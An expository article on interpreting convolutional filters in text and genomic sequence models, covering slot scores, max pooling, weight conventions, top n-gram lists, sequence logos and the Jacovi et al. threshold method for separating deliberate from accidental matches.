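# Reading convolutional filters in sequence models as n-gram detectors, and handling filters that mix several patterns

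## What a convolutional filter computes on a sequence of events

A convolutional neural network applies the same small sets of learned weights, called filters, at every position of its input. On a sequence, such as a sentence or a strand of DNA, a filter computes a single number for each short window. Researchers have trained these networks to sort film reviews into positive and negative, to classify questions by the type of answer they require, and to predict which stretches of the genome are open to proteins.

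A convolutional filter responds to only a few neighbouring items at a time, so people often read it as a detector for one short pattern, such as the phrase "not good" in a review or the site where a particular protein attaches to DNA. This reading is accurate for some filters, but others give high scores to two or more unrelated patterns or match only part of one, so listing one pattern per filter doesn't always show what the network relies on. Both the reading and its failures stem from the short calculation that produces a filter's score.

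### Turning events into numbers

The input is a discrete sequence, an ordered list of events from a fixed vocabulary. An event may be a word, a logged action or a DNA letter (language researchers usually say "token"). A run of n consecutive events is an n-gram, which geneticists call a k-mer. The running example is a server log with four event types: *fail* (a failed login), *login* (a successful one), *read* and *delete*. One user's log is *read, fail, login, read, delete, login*.

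There are two usual ways to turn these events into numbers. One is a one-hot vector, which has one coordinate for each event type, with a 1 for the type that occurred and 0 everywhere else, so *login* becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). This suits DNA, which has four letters, and most of the genomic models reviewed in *Genomics enters the deep learning era* (Routhier and Mozziconacci, 2022) use it. Text is harder to encode this way because vocabularies are large. *Effective Use of Word Order for Text Categorization with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Johnson and Zhang, 2014) uses one-hot vectors for the 30,000 most frequent words, so a window of three words becomes a vector of 90,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero.

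The other way to represent each event is an embedding, a much shorter vector that the network looks up in a table. Training usually adjusts the table along with the network's other weights. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, used vectors of 300 numbers that an earlier model had learned from 100 billion words of news. The two kinds of input are closely related because, as Johnson and Zhang pointed out, an embedding lookup is itself a convolution over one-hot vectors with a window of one event.

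### The filter score and its slots

Goldberg (2015), in *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing*, illustrates the need for windows with the sentences "it was not good, it was actually quite bad" and "it was not ...". A model that only adds up word vectors cannot tell them apart because they contain the same words. Giving every pair of adjacent words its own vector would fix that, but what the model learned about "quite good" would not help it with "very good".

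A filter avoids both problems. A filter of width n has n slots, one for each position in its window, and each slot has its own weight vector. Write f₁, f₂, …, fₙ for these vectors, v(x) for the vector of event x, and b for the bias, a constant that belongs to the filter. The filter score of the window that starts at position t is

score(t) = b + f₁·v(xₜ) + f₂·v(xₜ₊₁) + … + fₙ·v(xₜ₊ₙ₋₁)

where the dot means "multiply matching coordinates and add up the results". Each term after the bias is a slot score: what the event in that slot adds to the total.

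Suppose the log filter has width 2 and a bias of −1, with these slot scores:

| Event | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| fail | 2 | 0 |
| login | 1 | 2 |
| read | −0.5 | −1 |
| delete | −0.5 | 1 |

With one-hot input, these eight numbers are the filter's weights, because multiplying by a one-hot vector picks out a single weight. With embeddings, each number is the dot product of an event's embedding and a slot's vector. For example, if the embeddings are (1, 0) for *fail*, (0, 1) for *login*, (0, −0.5) for *read* and (−0.5, 0.5) for *delete*, and the vectors for slots 1 and 2 are (2, 1) and (0, 2), then *delete* in slot 2 scores −0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. In either case, we can compute the table once for the whole vocabulary, then score any window by looking up n numbers and adding them.

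A filter score is a sum of products that each involve a single event, so grouping the products by slot splits the score into slot scores without changing the total. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, used this split to examine filters they had trained on reviews of electronic products. One filter gave "still working perfect" a score of 6.42, with 1.58 from "still", 1.22 from "working" and 3.62 from "perfect". It also gave high scores to "still near perfect", "still working great" and "still holding strong", and "still" added 1.58 to each.

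An event's contribution therefore depends on its slot, not on its neighbours. In the log example, *fail, login* scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and *login, delete* scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Swapping the second events gives *fail, delete* and *login, login*, which score 2 each. Both pairs total 4, and the two totals would be equal for any weights. A filter cannot raise its score for one combination without also raising it for other n-grams that share an event in the same slot. This partly explains how unrelated n-grams can score high on the same filter.

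The restriction helps filters generalize. Johnson and Zhang noted that a filter with a high score for "I love" will probably score "we love" highly too, even if "we love" never occurred in training, because "love" adds the same amount to both scores. The restriction also keeps filters small. A width-3 filter over 30,000 one-hot words needs 90,000 weights, while a separate weight for every possible three-word combination would require 27 trillion.

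Slot scores can be negative, so training can produce a filter whose total score drops when a particular word appears. *Semi-supervised Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization via Region Embedding* (2015) gives the example of weights that are positive for each word of "easy to use" and negative for "not", so that the score is high when the phrase is present and "not" is absent.

Embeddings also constrain a filter, because events with similar vectors get similar slot scores. In the news vectors that Kim started from, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", presumably because the two words appear in the same kinds of sentence. A filter would need large weights to score them far apart. After the vectors were adjusted by training on film reviews, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "terrible". A table of slot scores therefore depends on both the filter and the embedding, and is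 out of date if either changes.

All this applies to a filter that takes the input events directly. In a deeper network, a second-layer filter still adds up contributions slot by slot, but each slot holds the output of first-layer filters, which already depends on several events, so the second-layer filter's score no longer splits into one number per event.

### From window scores to a prediction

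A sequence of L events contains L − n + 1 windows of width n. The log has six events and the filter has width 2, so there are five windows to score:

| Window | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Bias | Filter score | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read, fail | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| fail, login | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| login, read | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| read, delete | −0.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
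| delete, login | −0.5 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column shows each score after the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The bias is the same for every window, so it never changes which n-gram scores highest, and Jacovi and colleagues leave it out when they compare n-grams. But it does affect which scores are above zero. Without the bias of −1, *read, delete* would also have had a positive score.

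Many models also pad both ends of the sequence with blank events, so that the first and last real events pass through every slot. This raises the number of windows to L + n − 1. A blank adds nothing to a score if it is a vector of zeros, but some models use nonzero vectors. In one explanation from Jacovi and colleagues, two padding symbols in front of the word "my" add 0.7 and 1.65, more than the word itself.

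Max pooling then keeps only the highest value, which is 3 for the log. Some models pool before applying ReLU, which gives the same result because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. Pooling gives a fixed number of outputs however long the sequence is, which the final layer requires. An average would do that too, but Collobert, Weston, Bottou and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, chose the maximum because their task was to label the role a word plays in relation to a verb, and most words in a sentence have no bearing on that. When they counted how many of a sentence's 300 pooled values came from each position, most came from around the verb and the word to be labelled.

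The final layer is linear. For each class, it multiplies every pooled value by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. Suppose the log classifier has only this one filter, with pooled value p, and gives the class "alert" the score p − 1 and the class "normal" the score 1 − p. With p = 3, the scores are 2 and −2. The softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities, makes that a 98% probability of "alert". If the second event changes from *fail* to *read*, the best remaining windows score 0.5, and the probability of "alert" falls to 27%. Real models work the same way with more filters. Kim used 100 each of widths 3, 4 and 5, and this one-layer design beat the best earlier results on four of seven text classification tasks.

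Max pooling discards the number of matches and their order. The log "fail, login, fail, login, read, delete" contains the top-scoring pair twice, but its pooled value is 3, the same as for a single match. Kalchbrenner, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2014) objected to this loss in *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* and instead kept the k highest values in their original order. Johnson and Zhang divided documents into regions and pooled each one separately, which helped with sorting documents by topic. Genomic networks with several layers usually pool over short stretches, so that later layers still have rough positions.

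### The common view of filters as n-gram detectors

Jacovi and colleagues set out what they called the common wisdom about these networks in three steps, and credited it to Goldberg's primer:

1. Each filter detects n-grams, and specialises in one family of closely related ones.
2. Max pooling picks out the n-grams that are relevant to the decision.
3. The rest of the network classifies the text from those matches.

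Reading the filter as an n-gram detector works well in the log example. The filter's best match is a failed login followed by a successful one, pooling keeps that match, and the final layer turns it into an alert.

Shortly before the primer, Kalchbrenner and colleagues had written that a filter's trained weights amount to a feature detector for "a specific class of n-grams". To support this, they ranked every seven-word sequence in their validation and test data by its score on each of 288 detectors. They printed the top five sequences for four detectors, and the lists look coherent: one is full of praise, one is full of complaint, one centres on "not" and one centres on "too". But four detectors out of 288 is a small sample, and the top five matches give little evidence of what lower-ranked matches look like. Goldberg's primer says only that "ideally" each dimension of the output will specialise,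 and it offers the detector reading as an intuition, without measurements to support it.

Genomics researchers reached the same view because biologists already had a tool similar to a filter, the position weight matrix. It describes a motif, a short recurring pattern with some variation, by giving each possible letter a score at each position. The score is normally the logarithm of the ratio between the letter's frequency at that position in known examples and its frequency in background sequence. The sum of the scores of the letters in a window measures how well the window matches the motif.

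With one-hot DNA as input, the filter score formula is the same, with four slot scores per position. DeepBind, an early network for predicting where proteins bind, used a single convolutional layer as its motif detector. *Deepprune*, a later paper that builds on DeepBind's simplest version, writes out that version in full. The steps are the same as in the log example: one-hot letters, filter scores, ReLU, one maximum per filter over the whole sequence, and a weighted sum that gives a probability. *Basset* (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016), which presents a network that predicts which DNA is accessible in 164 cell types, describes first-layer filters as "akin to" position weight matrices. Of the network's 300 first-layer filters, 45% matched known protein motifs in a database built from separate laboratory experiments. This strongly supports the description for those filters but leaves it open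 for the other 55%.

Comparing filters to position weight matrices is still standard. *DeepGeSeq* (Li, 2026), a software library for genomic models, describes first-layer filters as position weight matrices and converts them into that form to search motif databases. However, its baseline model averages over the whole sequence, where DeepBind took a maximum. Every window with a positive score therefore counts towards the prediction, so the second step of the common view does not strictly apply. Routhier and Mozziconacci note that the first layer of a deep network is not guaranteed to hold the biologically important patterns, because training may spread them over all the layers.

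A biologist builds a position weight matrix from aligned examples of one motif, so a high score always means a resemblance to that motif. Training, by contrast, adjusts a filter's weights to make the model's predictions more accurate, and this does not require the highest-scoring windows to be versions of the same pattern.

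## Listing the n-grams a filter responds to

Researchers commonly start interpreting a trained filter in one of four ways. They inspect its weights, list the n-grams that score highest in real data, work out the highest-scoring n-gram the vocabulary allows, or align many high-scoring windows and summarise them in a diagram called a sequence logo. These methods can give quite different results for the same filter.

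### Reading the weights

In practice, people read a filter's table of slot scores, since the raw weights mean little when the input is embeddings. The table for a DNA filter of width 19 has 76 numbers and fits in one small picture, but the table for a word filter can have tens of thousands of numbers. The table determines the score of every window, but it doesn't show which n-grams occur in the data or how often.

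The zero point of the scores in the table is also arbitrary. Each slot holds exactly one event, so adding 1 to every score in a slot raises every filter score by 1. Subtracting 1 from the bias, or from every score in another slot, cancels the change. Here are four versions of slot 2 of the log filter, each with its matching bias. Slot 1 is the same in all four.

| | As trained | Scores sum to zero | Highest score is zero | *read* is zero |
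|---|---|---|---|---|
| fail | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| login | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| read | −1 | −1.5 | −3 | 0 |
| delete | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Bias | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | −2 |

The pair *fail, login* scores 3 in all four versions, and every other pair also keeps its score, so no amount of data could show which version is right.

Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, call these free constants "gauge freedoms", a term from physics, and count one for each position in a model that adds up letter scores. They drew logos of one model of how strongly the bacterial protein CRP binds to DNA under three conventions: scores that sum to zero at each position, scores relative to a chosen reference sequence, and scores relative to the best letter. The logos look different, but the model's predictions are identical. *Gaugefixer*, a software package from Martí-Gómez,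 McCandlish and Kinney (2026), converts models with millions of parameters to a chosen convention in seconds. *Interpretable Neural Networks based classifiers for categorical inputs* (2021) likewise warns that a neural network's weights should be interpreted only after a convention is fixed.

Many training procedures penalise large weights, and Posfai and colleagues show that such a penalty selects one version. The penalty, rather than the data, then determines which version is chosen.

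Only differences within a slot are safe to interpret. In every version above, *login* scores 3 more than *read* in slot 2. The claim that *read* counts against a match is less secure, because in the last column *read* scores zero and every other event scores higher. The same caution applies to tables computed from embeddings. In the product-review example "still working perfect", "perfect" adds 3.62 and "still" adds 1.58, but this doesn't prove that "perfect" matters more, since a constant could be moved from one slot to the other. We can safely say that "perfect" adds 0.97 more than "great" would in the same slot.

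The one exception is a model that represents blanks or unknown letters as vectors of zeros. An empty slot then adds nothing to the score, so moving a constant would change the scores of windows with empty slots. In such a model, zero has a definite meaning because it is the score of a blank.

### Listing the top n-grams in real data

A table of a filter's scores does not show which n-grams occur in the data. The most direct way to find out which of those the filter responds to is to run it over a corpus, sort the windows by score and read the top of the list. Every n-gram in the list occurs in natural text, and adding a constant to all the scores does not change the ranking.

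Jacovi and colleagues made such lists for one-layer networks they had trained to separate positive from negative reviews. They used three datasets: MR, with about 10,000 sentences and snippets from film reviews; Elec, with 200,000 training and 25,000 test reviews of electronic products; and Yelp, with 560,000 training and 38,000 test reviews of businesses. Each word started as a vector of 50 numbers from GloVe, which was learned from Wikipedia and news text, and training then adjusted the vectors. The filters were 2, 3 and 4 words wide, and the researchers tried 10 and 50 filters. These models are much smaller than Kim's.

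This is the top of the list for the Elec filter that favours "still working perfect":

| N-gram | Filter score | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| still working perfect | 6.42 | 1.58 | 1.22 | 3.62 |
| works - perfect | 5.78 | 1.91 | 0.25 | 3.62 |
| isolation proves invaluable | 5.61 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 4.19 |
| still near perfect | 5.60 | 1.58 | 0.40 | 3.62 |
| still working great | 5.45 | 1.58 | 1.22 | 2.65 |
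| works as good | 5.44 | 1.91 | 1.45 | 2.08 |
| still holding strong | 5.37 | 1.58 | 1.81 | 1.98 |

All seven phrases are praise, and most are about a product that works or keeps working. A reader who saw only the phrases would probably label the filter "still works well", but the slot scores are less uniform. "Isolation proves invaluable" has the highest score in slot 3 and the lowest in slot 1, while "still holding strong" has the lowest score in slot 3, which its slot 2 score offsets.

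A short list of the top-scoring n-grams can miss some of the patterns a filter detects. The training reviews contain millions of windows, so a second family of n-grams that scores slightly lower may not appear until the fiftieth or five-hundredth entry. One common phrase can fill the list if every occurrence is included, but listing each phrase only once hides how often it occurs. Jacovi and colleagues therefore examined every n-gram that passed a threshold they had set for the filter, rather than only the top few.

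Another option is to rank n-grams by both score and frequency. *Deepr* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2016) did this for a network that used hospital records to predict whether a patient would have an unplanned readmission within six months of a discharge. The researchers turned each patient's history into a sequence of codes for diagnoses and procedures, with special events for transfers and for the gap between visits, in five steps from under a month to over a year. The records came from a private Australian hospital chain and covered about 300,000 patients. The researchers matched each of 4,993 patients who had such a readmission with a randomly chosen patient from the rest. Without the time gaps, the network was right 75.4% of the time, against 72.7% for a simpler model that ignored the order of the codes. Adding the gaps barely changed the network's accuracy.

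To read the filters, Nguyen and colleagues collected the windows that produced large responses and kept the frequent ones. One filter's list had three entries, each combining type 2 diabetes with two other conditions: an irregular heartbeat and heart failure; vitamin D deficiency and an irregular heartbeat; and heart failure and acute kidney failure. These combinations make medical sense, which suggests that simple lists are useful outside text.

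However, the lists probably make the filters look more consistent than they are. The researchers picked the printed examples by chapter of the diagnosis codebook (metabolic disease, circulatory disease and pregnancy), which is partly why the entries for a filter share a topic. Another filter's list pairs an irregular heartbeat with acute appendicitis, then with sepsis, then with the adjustment of an implanted device. These entries have little in common apart from the heartbeat.

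The order of the codes is also a problem. Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the codes within each visit to generate more candidate patterns, and all 18 printed examples list their codes alphabetically. These examples are best read as sets of codes that occur close together, which is a weaker finding than a sequence of events.

### Maximising each slot over the vocabulary

A researcher can also ignore the corpus and find the n-gram that would score highest if any combination of events were allowed. The filter's score is a sum of independent contributions from each slot, so picking the highest-scoring event for each slot gives this n-gram without scoring every combination. That n-gram's score is an upper limit for the filter.

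The winning n-gram may be one that nobody has ever written. For the filter above, it is "saves delight invaluable", which scores 2.52 + 2.29 + 4.19 = 9.0, against 6.42 for the best natural n-gram. Jacovi and colleagues made the comparison for every filter in their Elec model. These are five of the nine they printed:

| Top natural n-gram | Score | Top possible n-gram | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| poorly designed junk | 7.31 | poorly displaying landfill | 10.28 |
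| still working perfect | 6.42 | saves delight invaluable | 9.00 |
| absolutely gorgeous . | 5.36 | complain gorgeous expect | 7.63 |
| one little hitch | 5.72 | path delight everyday | 9.54 |
| a mediocre product | 6.91 | began mediocre product | 8.42 |

On average across all the filters, the top natural n-gram scored 2.5 points, or 30%, below the top possible one. In the nine printed cases, the gap ranges from 18% to 40%. The point difference is more reliable than the percentage, because moving a constant into or out of the bias would change only the percentage.

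The top natural n-grams almost never had the highest-scoring word in every slot, and all nine examples had a low score in at least one slot. "A mediocre product" has the highest-scoring words in slots 2 and 3, but "a" adds only 0.35 in slot 1, where "began" would add 1.86.

Many of the best words for a slot appear in no high-scoring n-gram. In the "still working perfect" filter, the second-best word for slot 1 is "crt", presumably the old type of screen, with a score of 2.10. Jacovi and colleagues attribute this to max pooling. If "crt" rarely or never comes just before words that score well in slots 2 and 3, max pooling seldom selects an n-gram that starts with it. Its slot score then has almost no effect on predictions, so training does little to correct it and the value is essentially random. A list of the best words per slot therefore mixes words that affect predictions with words like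 "crt" that barely do, and telling them apart requires a corpus.

That explains the odd words but not the low-scoring slots in natural n-grams. Jacovi and colleagues proposed that a filter may detect several families of n-grams, each scoring high in different slots, or that some slots rule words out.

Slot maximisation is more useful for finding inputs that might make a model fail. Jacovi and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that inserting a few nonsense n-grams into a review could push several filters' activations far above their normal range and change the predicted class.

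### Aligning windows into a sequence logo

Geneticists usually want a summary of many windows, because a protein's binding site varies from one place in the genome to the next. The standard summary is a sequence logo, which takes four steps:

1. Run the filter over a set of sequences and score every window.
2. Keep the windows that score above a cut-off.
3. Stack them and work out the frequency of each letter in each slot.
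4. Draw a column of letters for each slot. The height of the column is the slot's information content, and each letter gets a share equal to its frequency.

With p(x) for the frequency of letter x in a slot, the information content of the slot in bits is

I = log₂ 4 + Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the four letters. A slot that always holds the same letter has 2 bits, a slot split evenly between two letters has 1 bit, and a slot with all four in equal numbers has 0 bits and is blank in the logo.

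The recipe doesn't specify the cut-off, and researchers have set it in many ways. For DeepCpG, a network that predicts chemical marks on DNA in single cells, Angermueller, Lee and colleagues (2017) kept every window that scored above half the filter's highest observed score. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, took only the best window from each sequence and discarded it if it scored below 70% of the highest possible score. *Deciphering epigenomic code for cell differentiation using deep learning* describes trying cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.8 of the range of scores and keeping the logo with the most information. *Massive experimental quantification allows interpretable deep learning of protein aggregation* uses a much stricter rule for very short filters on random protein sequences, keeping at most ten windows, each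 scoring at least 75% of the maximum.

A cut-off set relative to the highest observed score always keeps at least one window, but one set relative to the highest possible score may keep none. Leaving the bias aside, three of the nine printed Elec filters have no natural n-gram that reaches 70% of the possible score. For another filter, "still working perfect" reaches 71% but the next entry on the list reaches only 64%, so the "logo" would consist of one phrase. A cut-off at half the observed maximum would keep all seven entries. Koo and Eddy's rule suited their data better because they had planted one to five copies of known motifs in each of 25,000 artificial DNA sequences.

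*Cross-species analysis of enhancer logic using deep learning* builds its logos from random sequences instead of natural ones. It generates 4 million sequences of 20 letters, the width of the filters, and aligns the 100 that score highest for each filter. This keeps the make-up of the genome from biasing the logo. But there are over a trillion possible sequences of that length, and a pattern that fixes ten letters will match only about four of the 4 million. For filters whose patterns fix ten letters or more, most of the 100 aligned sequences will therefore be imperfect matches, and the logo will look less specific than the filter is.

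A more serious problem is that a logo treats all the windows as versions of one pattern. Suppose a log filter of width 4 gives 2 points each to *fail* in slot 1, *login* in slot 2, *read* in slot 3 and *delete* in slot 4, and nothing to anything else. Suppose also that 100 windows in the data reach the cut-off of 4 points, and that they are of two kinds. Fifty begin with *fail, login* and continue with more login attempts, so that slots 3 and 4 each hold *fail* or *login* equally often. The other fifty end with *read, delete* and begin with other work on files, so that slots 1 and 2 each hold *read* or *delete* equally often. The frequencies are then:

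| Event | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fail | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| login | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| read | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| delete | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% |

Taking the most frequent event in each slot gives *fail, login, read, delete*. This sequence looks like a break-in followed by file deletion, but it occurs in none of the 100 windows. Slot maximisation gives the same false answer, with a score of 8. A plain list of the windows would show the two kinds of window immediately.

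Only the logo's low height hints that it mixes two kinds of window. Each slot has 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits, or 2 bits in total, whereas either kind of window alone would give a logo with 6 bits. But a single, loosely defined pattern would also produce a low logo, so height can't distinguish the two cases. Choosing the cut-off that gives the most information could even hide the mixture. If one kind of window scored slightly higher than the other, a strict cut-off would drop the lower-scoring kind and leave a clean logo of the rest. Grouping the windows by their slot scores before drawing any logos avoids this problem.

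A logo also doesn't show whether the network makes much use of the filter, as Koo and Eddy point out. Angermueller and colleagues therefore also reported, for each of their 128 logos, how active the filter was on average and how closely its activity tracked the model's predictions. Another limitation is that a logo covers only one filter. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (2018) warns that the patterns in single filters may not be very informative, because networks tend to spread what they learn over many of them. The method is still used, however. *WTKO-CNN* (2026), a network that compares accessible DNA in normal cells and in cells with a gene knocked out, has 64 first-layer filters of width 10, and its developers merged the top k-mers for each filter into a consensus motif.

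### A filter that responds to missing letters

Logos can also include letters that lower the filter's score. Bartoszewicz, Seidel and Renard (2021), in *Interpretable detection of novel human viruses from genome sequencing data*, found such letters in networks that predict whether a short piece of DNA comes from an organism that can infect or sicken humans. They coloured each letter in a logo by its contribution to the network's output, and the contributions of some regularly appearing letters had the opposite sign to the filter's overall contribution. They attribute this to letters with negative weights that often sit beside letters whose positive weights outweigh them. The logo then reflects which letters tend to occur together in genomes as well as the filter's weights.

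Bartoszewicz and colleagues drew each logo twice for their virus network, which had 512 first-layer filters of width 15. They used the windows with the highest filter scores for one version and the windows that contributed most to the prediction for the other. The two versions agreed closely for all but one of the filters that contributed to the output.

The odd filter was the only one with a positive bias, and almost all its weights were negative. DNA sequencing machines output the letter N when they cannot identify a base, and this model represents N, like the padding at the ends of a sequence, as a vector of zeros. A window of only N's or padding therefore scores the bias, and real letters generally lower the score. With a bias of 0.5 and weights of −0.3, for example, a window with no real letters would score 0.5, a window with one would score 0.2, and a window with two would score −0.1,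 which ReLU turns into 0. The filter responded to the absence of real letters, with no preference among the four, and nearly all its highest scores came from padding.

The filter's logo was almost blank because the drawing method skips N's and the remaining letters followed no pattern. Someone going through 512 logos would most likely have dismissed the filter as noise. A list of its top windows with the N's left in would have shown that it responds to N's, and so would its weights, since zero has a definite meaning in this model.

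The filter's contributions to the output also differed clearly between viruses that infect humans and those that do not. Bartoszewicz and colleagues speculated that the reference genomes of the non-human viruses were of lower quality. If so, the network may have learned something about how people sequenced the viruses as well as about the viruses.

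## Deciding which matches count

Global max pooling returns a value for every filter, even when no n-gram in the sequence matches the filter's pattern. When *read* replaced *fail* in the log example, the pooled value was still 0.5, which both *read, login* and *delete, login* produced. Anyone who traced that value back to its source would list one of these pairs as a detection.

Jacovi and colleagues call such n-grams accidental, because they survive pooling only because no other n-gram in the text scored higher. A deliberate n-gram survives because the filter gives it a high score, and it is probably relevant to the decision. The final layer receives the scores but not the n-grams, so it can distinguish deliberate matches from accidental ones only by their scores. Jacovi and colleagues therefore assumed that each filter has a threshold below which pooled values don't matter for the prediction.

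### Finding a filter's threshold

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give the filter a class. This is the class for which the final layer gives the filter the largest weight. For the log filter, it is "alert" (1, against −1 for "normal").
2. Run the model on many texts. For each one, record the filter's pooled value and whether the model predicted the filter's class.
3. Calculate the purity of each candidate threshold t. Purity is the share of texts with a pooled value of at least t for which the model predicted the filter's class.
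4. Take the lowest threshold that reaches a chosen purity. Jacovi and colleagues found that 0.75 worked well.

Suppose the log filter now belongs to a larger model, so that its score no longer settles the prediction alone. Ten logs give these results:

| Pooled value | Logs with this value | Of these, predicted "alert" | Purity if this is the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3/3 = 100% |
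| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5/7 = 71% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 6/9 = 67% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6/10 = 60% |

The lowest threshold with a purity of at least 0.75 is 2. The pair *fail, login* passes with a score of 3, and *fail, delete* and *login, login* pass with 2. Half of the pooled values fall below the threshold, including any that come from *delete, login*.

The 80% purity is an average over all logs at or above the threshold. The model predicted "alert" for all three logs with a value of 3, but for only one of the two logs with a value of 2. A match that barely passes the threshold is therefore weaker evidence for an "alert" prediction than the 80% suggests.

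Purity also depends on how often the model predicts the class. In the bottom row, where every log passes, purity is 60% because the model predicted "alert" for six of the ten logs. If it had predicted "alert" for eight, purity would have been 80% with no threshold, and every match would have counted. If alerts were very rare, even a useful filter might never reach 75% purity. The review datasets mostly avoid this problem because they contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

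### Removing the values below the threshold

To test the thresholds, Jacovi and colleagues replaced ReLU in their trained models with a function that sets pooled values below the filter's threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If values below the threshold are irrelevant, accuracy should not fall. On the MR film reviews, with purity set at 0.75, the change removed about 44% of the pooled values and accuracy rose slightly. Results on the Elec product reviews were similar.

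The share of values removed varied greatly between filters. One filter in the MR model reached a purity of 0.75 only at a threshold that removed 99.99% of its values. With about 10,000 texts in the dataset, that leaves roughly one value. The model effectively ran without this filter, and its accuracy did not drop. Someone reading the filter's top n-grams could easily have given it a label that was irrelevant to the model's performance.

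This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes the model and measures the result. It supports the claim that the low values, taken together, are dispensable. But accuracy can stay level while some predictions become correct and others become incorrect. The experiment also does not establish that purity puts the thresholds in the right place. Removing the lowest 44% of each filter's values might have worked just as well, and a comparison with that simpler rule would have shown whether it did.

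A year later, Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, put the same function into trained image networks to make them harder to fool with slightly altered pictures. They used one cut-off for the whole network. On unaltered images, accuracy fell from 99.55% to 99.53% for handwritten digits. For small colour photographs, it fell from 89.46% to 87.52% in one network and from 94.31% to 92.58% in another. A single cut-off is much cruder than a separate threshold for each pooled value, but these losses are a reason to measure accuracy again before relying on thresholds in a deeper network.

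The function is now common in sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activations as a small number of active features drawn from a very large set. The autoencoders in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learn a separate threshold for each feature during training, which removes the need to estimate one afterwards. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) describes a network that detects students gaming their learning software. This network avoids estimating a threshold afterwards by counting a perfect filter match as 1 and anything less as 0.

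### Explaining a single prediction

Thresholds also shorten the explanation of a single prediction. Jacovi and colleagues trained a small Elec model with ten filters and applied it to a review of a product that "sucked", wasn't loud and had lights that didn't work. The model correctly predicted "negative". These are the n-grams that the ten filters passed on, with scores that leave out any bias (the dataset splits "didn't" into "did" and "n't"):

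| Pooled n-gram | Filter's class | Filter score | Reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| did n't work | negative | 4.83 | yes |
| a bad product | negative | 3.95 | yes |
| work overall a | positive | 3.59 | no |
| was not loud | negative | 3.04 | no |
| sucked was not | negative | 2.89 | yes |
| overall a bad | positive | 2.77 | no |
| lights did n't | negative | 2.42 | no |
| product sucked was | positive | 2.27 | no |
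| (blank) (blank) this | positive | 2.19 | no |
| (blank) this product | negative | 1.74 | no |

Thresholds remove n-grams such as "product sucked was" and "overall a bad", which the explanation would otherwise include as evidence that the review was positive. The three n-grams that remain are all complaints, and all come from negative filters. Each filter has its own threshold, so "sucked was not" passes with a score of 2.89 while "work overall a" fails with 3.59. Keeping the three highest scores would therefore have given a different explanation.

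Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, object that accidental n-grams still influence the decision. This is true of the original model, which uses ReLU. The seven n-grams below their thresholds make up 61% of the total score in the table, and the final layer multiplies each of their scores by a weight. The three-item explanation fully describes only the modified model, in which the other seven values are zero. It is worth checking that the modified model makes the same prediction for a text before relying on the short explanation.

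### Where purity can mislead

Purity measures how often a filter's high values coincide with a prediction, not how much they affect it. The first step picks the largest weight, so even a filter with weights close to zero gets a class. If that filter selects the same phrases as more influential filters, its purity will be high even though removing it would change almost nothing. Switching the filter off, called ablation, tests its effect directly.

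Research on larger models suggests that this gap can be wide. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) examined sparse autoencoder features from every layer of two language models. Features that clearly responded to particular input words rarely had a clear effect on the words the model produced. The responsive features were mostly in early layers, while those that affected the output were mostly in late layers. In a one-layer convolutional network, only the final layer separates a filter from the output, so the gap is probably smaller.

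Overall accuracy can also hide a filter's importance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) discusses an earlier finding that a unit's preference for one class poorly predicts how much overall accuracy depends on that unit. But the preference turned out to predict the unit's importance for recognising specific classes reasonably well. A threshold test on data with many classes should therefore report accuracy for each class.

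Jacovi and colleagues point out that purity also falls as a model gains filters, because the model's decision then depends on more filters and each one agrees with it less often. A purity threshold of 0.75 will therefore remove more n-grams from a model with 50 filters than from one with 10, even if the filters are equally specific. Jacovi and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold separately for each model and dataset, using training or validation data.

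Giving each filter a single class is also less natural when there are more than two classes. In a six-class question classifier that Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze studied, the word "who" contributed 0.37 to "human" and 0.07 to "entity", and counted against the other four classes. A filter for "who" would get the class "human", and every "who" question that the model labelled "entity" would lower the filter's purity. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg released code that accepts more than two classes, but they had not tested it extensively on such data.

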